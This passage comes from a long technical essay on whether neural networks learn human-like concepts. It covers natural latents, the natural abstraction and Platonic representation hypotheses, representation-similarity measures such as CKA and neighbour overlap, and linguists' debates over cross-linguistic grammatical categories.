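Even with 1,000 flips, the bias is only an approximate natural latent, and the size of the errors depends on how precisely someone states the bias. For a coin with a bias near one half, the errors are roughly as follows.

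| Bias rounded to the nearest | Mediation error: information the batches still share | Redundancy error: uncertainty after seeing one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 bits | 2.7 bits |

Coarse rounding omits information that the batches share, while fine rounding adds a digit that can't be determined from one batch. Larger batches allow finer rounding, but the trade-off remains because both errors depend on the size of the rounding step relative to the standard error. A concept can therefore be natural without having a single natural degree of precision.

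### Translating between two agents

The main result in *Natural Latents* concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each built a model of the same observations. Alice wants to be sure that her latent $\Lambda_A$ is a function of Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$, so that anyone who knew the value of $\Lambda_B$ could in principle work out $\Lambda_A$. She can't look inside Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

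- Alice and Bob divide the observations into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- They assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in those parts.
- Each agent's latent satisfies mediation.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which makes it a natural latent.

Redundancy is enough because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda_A$ and therefore share all the information in it. Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ is a mediator, so it contains all the information they share. $\Lambda_B$ must therefore determine $\Lambda_A$.

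$X_1$ is itself a mediator, so Bob could be using it as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so $X_1$ must determine her latent. The same is true of $X_2$, so the guarantee requires redundancy, meaning that each variable alone determines her latent.

The result survives small errors. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within $\varepsilon_{med}$ and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within $\varepsilon_{red}$, then

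$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{med} + 2\varepsilon_{red}$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with the coin. They consider two batches of 1,000 flips and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Bob's latent is the bias, so $\varepsilon_{med}$ is zero. In place of Alice's latent they take the median of a batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees one batch can nearly always tell the median of the other. The average uncertainty left is 0.058 bits, and almost all of it comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The bias therefore determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. (The median is not a natural latent, because the batches have more in common than which side came up more often, but this direction of the theorem needs only its redundancy.)

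For an unmatched feature, the network takes Alice's role and a person takes Bob's. If the feature tracks a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that the person's concepts determine it, which would be a strong reason to expect a translation. The guarantee requires that the person assign the same probabilities to the observations as the network does, and have concepts that explain every connection between those observations. The first condition fails when the network can predict something people can't, and a non-human concept would be most likely in those cases.

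With the roles reversed, the theorem gives a reason to look for human concepts inside networks. If "dog" is a natural latent and a network models the relevant observations well, its variables contain the information about dogs. The theorem allows that information to be spread across several features, or mixed with other information in a single feature.

### Gaps between the theorems and the hypothesis

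Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review before this theorem appeared, and most of their objections apply to it as well.

One objection is that information theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function is one-to-one, its output contains all the information in the input, so information theory treats the two as equivalent even though nobody could recover the input from the output in practice. Bob's latent might likewise determine Alice's without there being any practical way to compute hers from his. Wentworth accepts this objection, which implies that a network could represent a familiar concept in a form that no probe or SAE would find.

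Another objection is that whether information is redundant depends on how the world is divided into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side is not redundant in that description, because the distance reveals nothing about it. Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, so space provides the right division. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt this, since physicists routinely use centres of mass.

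The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into parts. This is more of a problem for text than for a gas, because different divisions of text would yield different natural latents. Two halves of a document share a topic, while two sentences containing the same word share that word's meaning.

The theory has made progress on a third problem. According to an earlier result, the telephone theorem, information that passes through an endless chain of intermediate steps either survives perfectly or disappears in the limit. But most useful concepts apply at shorter range. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem avoids the infinite limit, since it applies to any two parts of the world and tolerates errors.

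No theorem shows that learners will adopt natural latents, which is the largest gap in the argument. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited bandwidth would tend to adopt them, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that still mediates. The claims that natural abstractions form a discrete set and that they are compact are also unproven. Wentworth once called a version of the compactness claim "basically proven" but later conceded that this was too strong. Chan, Lang and Jenner find many of the claims plausible but think people should base their belief on examples and experiments. They noted in 2023 that nobody had yet run a major test.

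Ordinary concepts also fit the definition awkwardly. You can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" is not redundant across the atoms. Wentworth and Lorell instead take large random groups of dogs as the parts. You could learn what dogs are generally like from either of two groups of 1,000, even if some of the dogs had three legs. But this leaves open how a learner recognises a dog from its parts. In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, they consider requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the dog. They add that the simple version of this condition fails, because someone could encode information across the parts so that it can be recovered from any 2% of them but not from any single part.

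A reader raised a further problem there. If "dog" is a natural latent, then so is "grey dog with three legs", and the number of such combinations is astronomical. The theory doesn't specify which of them a network would learn. A feature for three-legged grey dogs could therefore be natural and still look arbitrary to a person labeling it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that only one to ten researchers work full-time on such questions.

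### Cameras and goals

Some critics argue that learners arrive at the same concepts because the learners are alike, and that the world's structure has little to do with it.

Two systems could explore the same surroundings with the same goals, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. Only the first would acquire a concept of blue. Few supporters of the hypothesis would conclude that blue is unnatural, since the difference comes from the cameras. But critics say that for any concept, somebody could design senses that would prevent a learner from acquiring it.

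Goals can have the same effect. Suppose players in a game move a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white squares and flip the squares' colours. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory, but the first has a use for the concept "top half" and the second for "rim". A player with ample memory might need neither concept, because it could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares.

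Supporters of the natural abstractions argument reply that if both players in the game share one grid, each has to predict the other's moves and so has a reason to learn the other's categories. This gives a reason to expect convergence only when the world contains someone who already cares about the rim.

Wentworth gives a more general answer in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A mind's goals and data affect which abstractions it picks, but not the set it picks from. An alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would have no concept of a tree, but any alien that had one would have ours, because the set contains no slightly different version of "tree". This answer depends entirely on abstractions being discrete, which is one of the claims that no theorem supports.

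Other readers in that discussion pointed out that some concepts depend more than others on the people who use them. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on human instincts and history. Even if the hypothesis holds for physical objects, it may give little reason to expect a network to arrive at human moral concepts unless it learns them from people.

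### Shared data as a rival explanation

Language models learn from people, which makes any overlap between their concepts and human ones hard to interpret. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis, like those of the related Platonic representation hypothesis, attribute the overlap to the structure of reality, while critics attribute it to the training data. People wrote the text in human languages, about subjects that interest them, and took the photographs with cameras that record the light human eyes can see. Two networks that learn from this material may resemble each other, and us, because both have learned the human view of the world.

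A supporter could answer that a network trained on sufficiently varied data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would learn about the world itself. Critics respond that people designed the instruments and decided what to measure. That is true, but it makes their position hard to test, because every dataset reflects someone's choice about what to collect.

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, offers a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Researchers found human chess concepts in its network, which Chan, Lang and Jenner count as evidence for natural abstractions. Human data cannot explain this overlap, although AlphaZero and human players share the rules and the aim of winning.

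Some critics also object to a favourite example of the theory's proponents, the temperature of a gas, because temperature has a different physical basis in a gas of molecules than in a gas of photons. This objection has little force against natural latents, because their definition concerns only how the parts of a given system are related. A more serious objection is that physicists have to choose which details to average over when they move from molecules to a large-scale description, and another observer might choose differently. Mass raises a similar difficulty. Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents will carry over from old scientific theories to new ones, but no single quantity in relativity has all the properties that mass had for Newton.

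The dispute about causes matters less for judging features in language models than in models trained on other material. Both sides expect a language model's features to overlap heavily with human categories, because the model learned from human text, but they disagree about the other models. If the overlap comes from the data, features that match no human category should be much more common in a network trained on protein structures than in one trained on English text.

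### What would count against the hypothesis

When two learners form different concepts, supporters of the hypothesis can attribute the difference to the learners' senses, data, memory or goals. Each explanation is reasonable by itself. But if the hypothesis covers only learners that are alike in all four respects, it comes close to the claim that identical learners learn the same concepts.

A better version of the hypothesis makes predictions whose failure these excuses could not explain away. For example, people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, which is not evidence against the hypothesis, but they should acquire the concept after a few encounters. If someone moved to a city, worked on a laptop for ten hours a day and still had no concept of a laptop, that would be evidence that "laptop" is not a natural abstraction.

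By this standard, there is some evidence against the hypothesis. Pacific navigators traditionally kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island off to one side and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this. Some thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although sometimes no such island existed. The navigators struggled with maps drawn as if from above. Both groups were human and understood sailing between islands, yet a few examples were not enough for either to learn the other's way of representing a voyage. The anthropologists eventually understood the navigators' method, so the case is evidence only against quick learning.

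Discreteness can also be tested. Wentworth compares concepts to clusters of points on a page. One sorting method might find six clusters, another might merge them into a top and a bottom half, and a third might group them into three columns. The methods may place the edges slightly differently, but there should be no smooth series of groupings from six clusters to one. Finding such a series among the concepts of different learners would be evidence against the hypothesis.

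The cleanest test compares nearly identical learners. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite experiments in which small networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task. Differences in senses or goals can't explain why they diverged. The result doesn't refute a hypothesis about "most" learners, but it shows that even identical training doesn't guarantee matching representations.

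### Word classes and colour names

One of Wentworth's readers objected that different languages and cultures produce different abstractions, even though all people have nearly the same brain. Differences in word classes between languages appear to support this objection. For example, Chamorro has a class that contains the words for "go", "big" and "person".

But children who grow up with Chamorro hear different sentences from children who grow up with English, so the theorem's assumptions don't hold between the two groups. Within one language, a word's class behaves somewhat like a natural latent. Two large samples of sentences that contain the word would each reveal its class, and the class would explain part of what the samples have in common. The hypothesis therefore predicts that speakers of the same language will converge on its classes and that outsiders can learn them, but not that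 all languages will have the same classes.

The variation does count against a stronger reading. The same reader distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, which allows many good ways to divide up a subject, from a "unique" one, which allows only one. Word classes fit the useful version, since adjectives resemble verbs in Cantonese, resemble nouns in Martuthunira, and form their own class in English. These are a few separate options, like different ways to group clusters on a page. The boundaries between classes are less clear, because languages differ in how they classify individual words such as "intelligent". A supporter of discreteness would have to treat the boundaries as convention and claim only that the typical members are natural.

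Colour names allow a more precise comparison, because researchers can show the same colours to everyone. For the World Color Survey, begun in the 1970s, linguists asked about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages to name 330 colour chips. The languages differ considerably, and many have a single word for both green and blue. But their naming systems vary much less than the possible ways of dividing up the chips.

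Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain both the differences and the limits as a trade-off. More colour words allow a speaker to be more precise, but they make the system more complex. In the model, $M$ is the colour that the speaker has in mind, $W$ is the word and $U$ is the colour that the listener has to work out. An efficient language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

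$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits two variables share. $I(M;W)$ measures the complexity of the naming system and $I(W;U)$ its accuracy, while $\beta$ sets the weight given to accuracy. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages in the survey come close to the best possible trade-off between the two, and that small differences in $\beta$ account for much of the variation between languages.

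As $\beta$ rises in the model, new colour categories appear at particular values, which resembles the discreteness Wentworth expects. In both the model and real languages, however, the categories have soft boundaries, and large areas of colour have no agreed name. A feature that fired on both greens and blues would have no single English name, but many of the surveyed languages have a word that covers both.

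The limits on colour names come partly from the human eye. Zaslavsky and colleagues measured the similarity of colours on a scale based on human vision. A learner with different colour sensors would have a different scale and perhaps different efficient categories. Colour naming is therefore good evidence that similar learners facing the same task develop a narrow range of category systems. It is much weaker evidence about a network's categories, unless the network has learned which colours look alike to people.

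## Measuring how far networks agree with each other and with people

Researchers can measure how far two networks agree by comparing which items each network represents as similar, for example whether both place "robin" closer to "sparrow" than to "hammer". They compare similarities because they can't compare the activations directly. One network may use 768 numbers per item and another 4,096, and the numbers have no common meaning. The same method can compare a network with people, who can say which items seem alike to them.

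### Shared neighbours and whole maps

Suppose researchers want to compare an image network with a language model, using 1,000 photographs with captions. They give the photographs to the image network and the captions to the language model, and record one activation arrow per item. For each photograph they find the 10 others whose arrows point in the most similar directions, and they do the same for each caption. If 3 of the 10 neighbours of a lighthouse photograph belong to the same items as the neighbours of its caption, the lighthouse scores 0.3. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the average of these scores:

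$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours that item $i$ has in network $A$.

If the two networks were unrelated, each neighbour in one would have a 10 in 999 chance of also being a neighbour in the other, so the expected score would be about 0.01. Only about one item in 12,000 would share three or more neighbours by chance. An average of 0.3 over 1,000 items is far above chance, but the networks still disagree on an average of seven neighbours in every ten.

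Neighbour overlap is a local measure, and it ignores how far away the neighbours are. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a global measure that uses every pair of items. Researchers subtract the average arrow from each item's arrow and then multiply the arrows together in pairs, which gives a table $K$ of 1,000 by 1,000 similarities for each network. CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

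$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^A_{ij} K^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} (K^B_{ij})^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if the tables are identical apart from their scale. Large entries count most, so CKA mainly reflects the broad layout. If two networks both place 500 animals far from 500 tools but arrange the members of each group in unrelated ways, CKA will be close to 1, while neighbour overlap will be only about 2%. Conversely, stretching a network's long distances more than its short ones can lower CKA even though every item keeps the same neighbours.

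### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, much as photographs and text are different shadows of the same world. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, because larger networks are more likely to reach the best solution, and because training favours simple solutions.

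Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that performed best on a range of tasks also had the most similar representations. They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models shared more neighbours with the image networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. That is about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a sign of major differences.

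They also proved that certain idealised learners would converge exactly. The proof assumes that each kind of observation preserves all the information about an event, but a caption leaves some out. In one test, more detailed captions increased the overlap.

They also worked out which colours are alike in two ways, from how often colours occur together in pictures and from language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched human colour perception. A model trained only on text can therefore learn something about how colours look to people, because people's descriptions contain that information.

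The hypothesis is close to the convergence claim in Wentworth's argument, but it concerns similarities between items, not whether any one variable is a natural latent.

### Corrections for chance and for crowding

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is width, because the chance level of CKA rises with the number of directions along which activations vary. The chance level of neighbour overlap depends only on the number of items and neighbours. With 1,000 items, two unrelated networks would have a CKA of about 0.02 if each varied evenly along 20 directions, and about 0.3 if each varied evenly along 300.

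Depth is the other cause, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. If the networks have 24 and 32 layers, that makes 768 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and recalculate the best score many times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated pairings exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

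$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

A CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would fall to 0.17, while a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would fall only slightly, to 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the image networks on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since networks with identical representations would also have identical neighbourhoods.

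However, a picture's nearest neighbour in a collection of 1,000 may not be very similar to it. The closest match for a photograph of a car might be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The closest match could now be a car in the same pose for an image network, and a caption about the same model of car for a language model. The overlap between the two networks' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share coarse structure but organise the details differently.

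Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall is at least partly due to the change of scale, since the 10 nearest items in a larger collection lie closer together. But their measurements suggest that this crowding doesn't fully explain the fall. As they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the typical overlap between image and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly fell. Networks can therefore agree on fine detail when they have learned from the same data.

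The division between coarse and fine is less clear in another of Koepke and colleagues' tests, which used labelled photographs and long captions. They ranked all the distances in each network and compared the rankings. Within classes such as a single breed of dog, agreement between image and language networks was 77–85% of the agreement between image networks. Between class averages, agreement between image and language networks was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. On these figures, image and language networks disagree about as much between classes as within them.

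### Whether global convergence really disappeared

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items (999 links for 1,000 items), and measured the share of links that two networks have in common. After calibration, tree overlap increased with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

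You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two networks disagreed about its length. The table shows how much of each score remained as they made the requirement stricter. The second column, calculated from their formula, gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other.

| Tolerance | Weight after a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap retained | Tree overlap retained |
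|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall in the bottom row is unsurprising, because any two networks that aren't identical would lose most of their score there. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

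The global half of that conclusion is weak because tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the tree links that image and language networks shared. This also explains why the two scores correlated at 0.968 in You and colleagues' data.

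Shi and colleagues have a different reason to doubt that global convergence disappeared. The chance level of CKA varies between layers, and when researchers calibrate the best score from all layers, the threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level. If that level rises faster than the score as models grow, calibration can remove a real trend or even reverse it. They measured the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models:

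| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. Calibration may therefore have caused the loss that Gröger and colleagues reported, and whether networks converge globally remains open.

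The evidence for any trend with size is weak. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three models will line up in order of size by chance one time in six. The trend can also reverse when researchers prepare the activations differently. When Shi and colleagues used another standard method on BLOOMZ, the trend at a middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The finding that image and language networks share more neighbours than expected by chance is much better supported than the claim that they become more alike as they grow.

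### Agreement with human categories

Networks that agree perfectly with each other may still disagree with people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks agree with people, using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. Participants in those experiments rated how well 1,049 items, such as "chair" or "robin", represented 34 categories, such as furniture or birds.

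Shani and colleagues clustered words by their activations in each of more than 40 language models, using as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model did better than chance, and the typical score at a model's best layer was about 0.55. Size made little difference, and BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec, a much simpler method that learns from which words occur near each other, also performed comparably to modern models. Agreement on broad categories may therefore require little more than statistics about which words occur together.

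The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the activations for "robin" were closer to those for "bird" than the activations for "penguin" were. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that best separated the categories matched the typicality ratings less well than the models' input layers did.

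This is good evidence that overall distance between activations doesn't follow human typicality. The models could still represent typicality along one direction that contributes little to the overall distance.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of clusters by adding the information the clusters preserve about individual items to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. Human categories scored worse than the models' clusters, but this was almost guaranteed, because the distances are measured in the model's own activations and the clustering algorithm is designed to keep them short.

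Zaslavsky and colleagues measured colour names against human perception and found that human categories were close to optimal. Researchers have since applied the same kind of analysis to grammatical person, tense and words like "this" and "that", according to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026). *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies it to words for relatives, and cautions that the framework usually assumes an ideal listener and error-free communication. Whether human categories look efficient depends heavily on whose sense of similarity the researcher uses.

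### Replies and contrary results

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the experiment with SAE features. They counted two words as similar if they activated heavily overlapping sets of features. This measure recovered human categories no better than raw activations did, even though researchers use SAE features to make models easier to interpret. It also had essentially no correlation with typicality. The results followed the model's own similarities more closely than human ones.

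Bolik and colleagues also tested whether the features that fire on a noun keep firing when an adjective comes before it. Between 20% and 60% of them typically stopped, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The share rose as the researchers added more adjectives. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun in earlier layers, so the model had not necessarily lost the information.

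Studies that ask models questions often find closer agreement with people. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models rated how strongly they related 751 English nouns to 14 aspects of meaning. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against an expected maximum of about 0.78. When models instead listed the properties of concepts, the best reached only about 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.97. Models agreed with one another more than with people on both tasks, and the gap was larger when they listed properties.

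*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to people's ratings of 766 words. The improvement varied across the ten aspects of meaning studied, and model size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity to individual raters.

People also separate some kinds of knowledge that models mix. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026), people's associations, definitions and categories formed three distinct networks of concepts, while those of Mistral and Llama 3 partly overlapped. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, the models were likely to give an associated word such as "table".

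A model's answers and its activations may agree with people to different degrees. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares models with people using their judgements about sets of three items, partly because no general method exists for deciding which part of a network to compare with human knowledge. Using judgements makes the comparison fairer but reveals less about features, which researchers extract from activations. A model could rate how typical robins and penguins are exactly as people do without having a feature that corresponds to "typical bird".

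### Neighbours without boundaries

Networks can agree closely with each other on points where they differ from people. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models ranked the similarities between descriptions within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Shani and colleagues found typicality correlations between models and people that were mostly below 0.2. The two studies used different items and methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but high agreement between language models doesn't guarantee agreement with people. If two models share a feature that hasn't been matched to a human concept, that is some evidence that the feature isn't an accident of one training run, but it isn't evidence that people have the concept.

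Even when a network and a person agree about neighbours, they may draw different boundaries. For example, three people might look at 100 shades in a row from green to blue. An English speaker might divide them after shade 50, another person might divide them after shade 60, and a speaker of a language with one word for both colours would not divide them at all. All three could still agree on every shade's neighbours, so their neighbour overlap would be 1.

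Shani and colleagues set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories, and a different number would have produced different boundaries from the same activations. An SAE feature has its own boundary, between the items on which it fires and those on which it doesn't. To find out whether a feature that fires on green things matches the English word "green", a researcher has to test it on the shades that English speakers find hardest to name.

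## Choosing human categories and testing a multilingual model against them

Testing a feature against a grammatical category is harder than testing it against a colour word, because linguists use words like "dative" and "adjective" for categories that differ between languages. A researcher has to decide which language's dative to look for before testing whether a model has learned it.

### Descriptive categories and comparative concepts

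In *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, Haspelmath (2010) argues that linguists use the same names for two different things. A descriptive category, which he capitalizes, as in "the Russian Dative", belongs to the grammar of one language. A comparative concept, which he writes in lower case, is a definition linguists create to compare languages.

He separates the two because each language has its own tests for its categories. Linguists identify adjectives in Mandarin with different tests from the ones they use in Russian, and many tests that work in one language don't exist in another. Some arguments about individual words never end because the answer depends on which tests a linguist decides to count. For example, the Thai word *dii*, "good", may be a verb or an adjective, the French *je* may be a pronoun or an agreement marker, and the English *'s*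 may be a word or a suffix.

Haspelmath uses an argument from the linguist Peter Culicover against the idea that all languages draw on a universal stock of categories and subcategories. "Enough" is the only English degree word that follows its adjective, as in "big enough", so it forms a class with one member. If the universal stock contained even that class, it would have to contain every set of words that could share any grammatical property, and the claim that languages draw on it would rule nothing out.

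Comparison still needs definitions. Suppose a linguist wants to test the claim that dative markers are always at least as long as accusative markers in languages that have both. The linguist must first know which markers are datives. Haspelmath defines a dative case as a marker that can identify the recipient of a physical transfer, such as the person to whom someone gives or sells a thing, provided that the language marks the thing itself differently. The names in grammar books turn out to be a poor guide:

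| Descriptive category | What it can mark | Matches "dative case"? |
|---|---|---|
| Russian Dative | recipients | yes |
| Finnish Allative | recipients | yes |
| Nivkh Dative-Accusative | someone who is made to do something, but not recipients | no |

(Nivkh is a language of the Russian Far East.)

A match means only that a category has the property in the definition. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative, for example, differ in their other uses. Russian speakers use the Dative for a person who feels cold, as in *mne kholodno* ("I am cold"), and Finnish speakers use the Allative for movement onto a surface, as in *pöydälle* ("onto the table").

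On this account, a comparative concept can be more or less useful, but not true or false. Haspelmath gives the example of a dispute over whether nouns can have tense in Guaraní, a language spoken mainly in Paraguay. Two linguists counted any marker that affects when its noun applies as tense, and concluded that nouns can have it. Another used a much narrower definition and concluded that they can't. Since they agreed about the markers, their dispute was over what "tense" means. Two researchers could disagree in the same way about whether a model has a "tense feature".

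The distinction also affects what counts as a human category. A feature that fired on every use of the Russian Dative would match a category that all Russian speakers have, while one that fired on marked recipients in any language would match a concept that, according to Haspelmath, speakers neither have nor need. Linguists use that concept and can communicate about it, so it would still be human by Freiesleben's standard, under which one such person is enough.

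### Categories as clusters of properties

Spike (2020), in *Fifty shades of grue*, accepts that nobody can define "noun" in a way that fits every language, but argues that the category can still be useful. Biologists disagree about what a species is but still make reliable predictions about species. On Spike's view, a linguistic category is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together, though any one of them may be missing in a given language. If a category leads to successful predictions about individual languages, linguists don't need to strictly separate descriptive categories from comparative concepts.

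Suppose a linguist starts work on an undescribed language and finds that the words for "dog", "tree" and "stone" behave alike. If nouns are a cluster, the linguist can predict that these words will combine with a word for "this" and that speakers can use them to refer to things without an extra marker. Either prediction may fail, but such predictions should be right more often than guesses.

Spike tested the idea on Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences from many languages. Its annotators use a shared list to label every word's part of speech and grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense. In his 2019 talk *Do nouns and verbs exist?*, he reported that the categories form clusters within and across languages, and that the labels predict features of individual languages. This is some evidence for his view, but annotators of different languages follow the same guidelines,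 which may account for part of the similarity.

The dispute depends on whether the categories of different languages are causally connected. *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different* (Haspelmath, 2018) contrasts grammatical categories with the red fox. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a red fox can infer a great deal about it, because red foxes form a group whether or not anyone observes them. Calling a Spanish construction "progressive" adds nothing to a full description of it. The categories of two languages have no such connection unless the languages have influenced each other or share an ancestor. Comparative concepts are more like "mountain" or "planet", which scientists define for their own purposes and can redefine, as astronomers did in 2006 when they excluded Pluto.

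Biologists can also explain why the properties of a species stay together, since its members inherit the same genes and face the same environment. In *homeostatic property clusters*, Haspelmath (2021) objects that linguists don't understand the corresponding mechanisms for categories of tense and aspect. He adds that the English Perfect and the Spanish Perfect would still need separate descriptions, because speakers use them under different conditions. Geologists looking for oil can check their success independently, but he doubts that linguists can.

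The objection about mechanisms is weaker for nouns and verbs. Haspelmath himself traces the contrast between them to a cause found in every community of speakers, the way people talk about things and events.

Other linguists take positions closer to Spike's. Rijkhoff (2021), in *homeostatic property clusters*, holds that cross-linguistic categories can support predictions if linguists sample languages properly and state whether they define a category by form, meaning or function. The book chapter *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing* proposes that a category can inherit properties from several more general ones. The Russian Dative could then belong to several general categories, including recipient markers, a many-to-many arrangement that Haspelmath considers unhelpful.

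### What the two views predict inside a model

The point about causal connections applies differently to a multilingual model. Most Russian and Finnish speakers learned their grammar from different people, but a model learns both languages with one set of weights and can save capacity by using one feature for two similar categories. Two languages with no historical connection can therefore have a causal connection inside a model. Haspelmath allows that people who learn different languages might converge on the same categories because those categories are so useful. His argument is about how linguists should describe languages, so finding a shared feature would not refute it.

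A researcher who follows Haspelmath would label a feature by comparing it with one grammar at a time. A feature for the Russian Dative should fire on recipients and also on people who are cold, and it need not fire in Finnish. If the model uses some features for both the Russian Dative and the Finnish case that marks recipients, those features should be active mainly on recipients, where the two cases overlap.

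A researcher who follows Spike would look for features that work in many languages, respond strongly to typical members of a category and become less reliable at its edges. They would test a noun feature found in ten languages by using it to predict which words behave alike in an eleventh. If categories were universal in the Chomskyan sense, the simplest expectation would be a feature with the same boundary in every language that has the category.

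### Grammatical features across 23 languages

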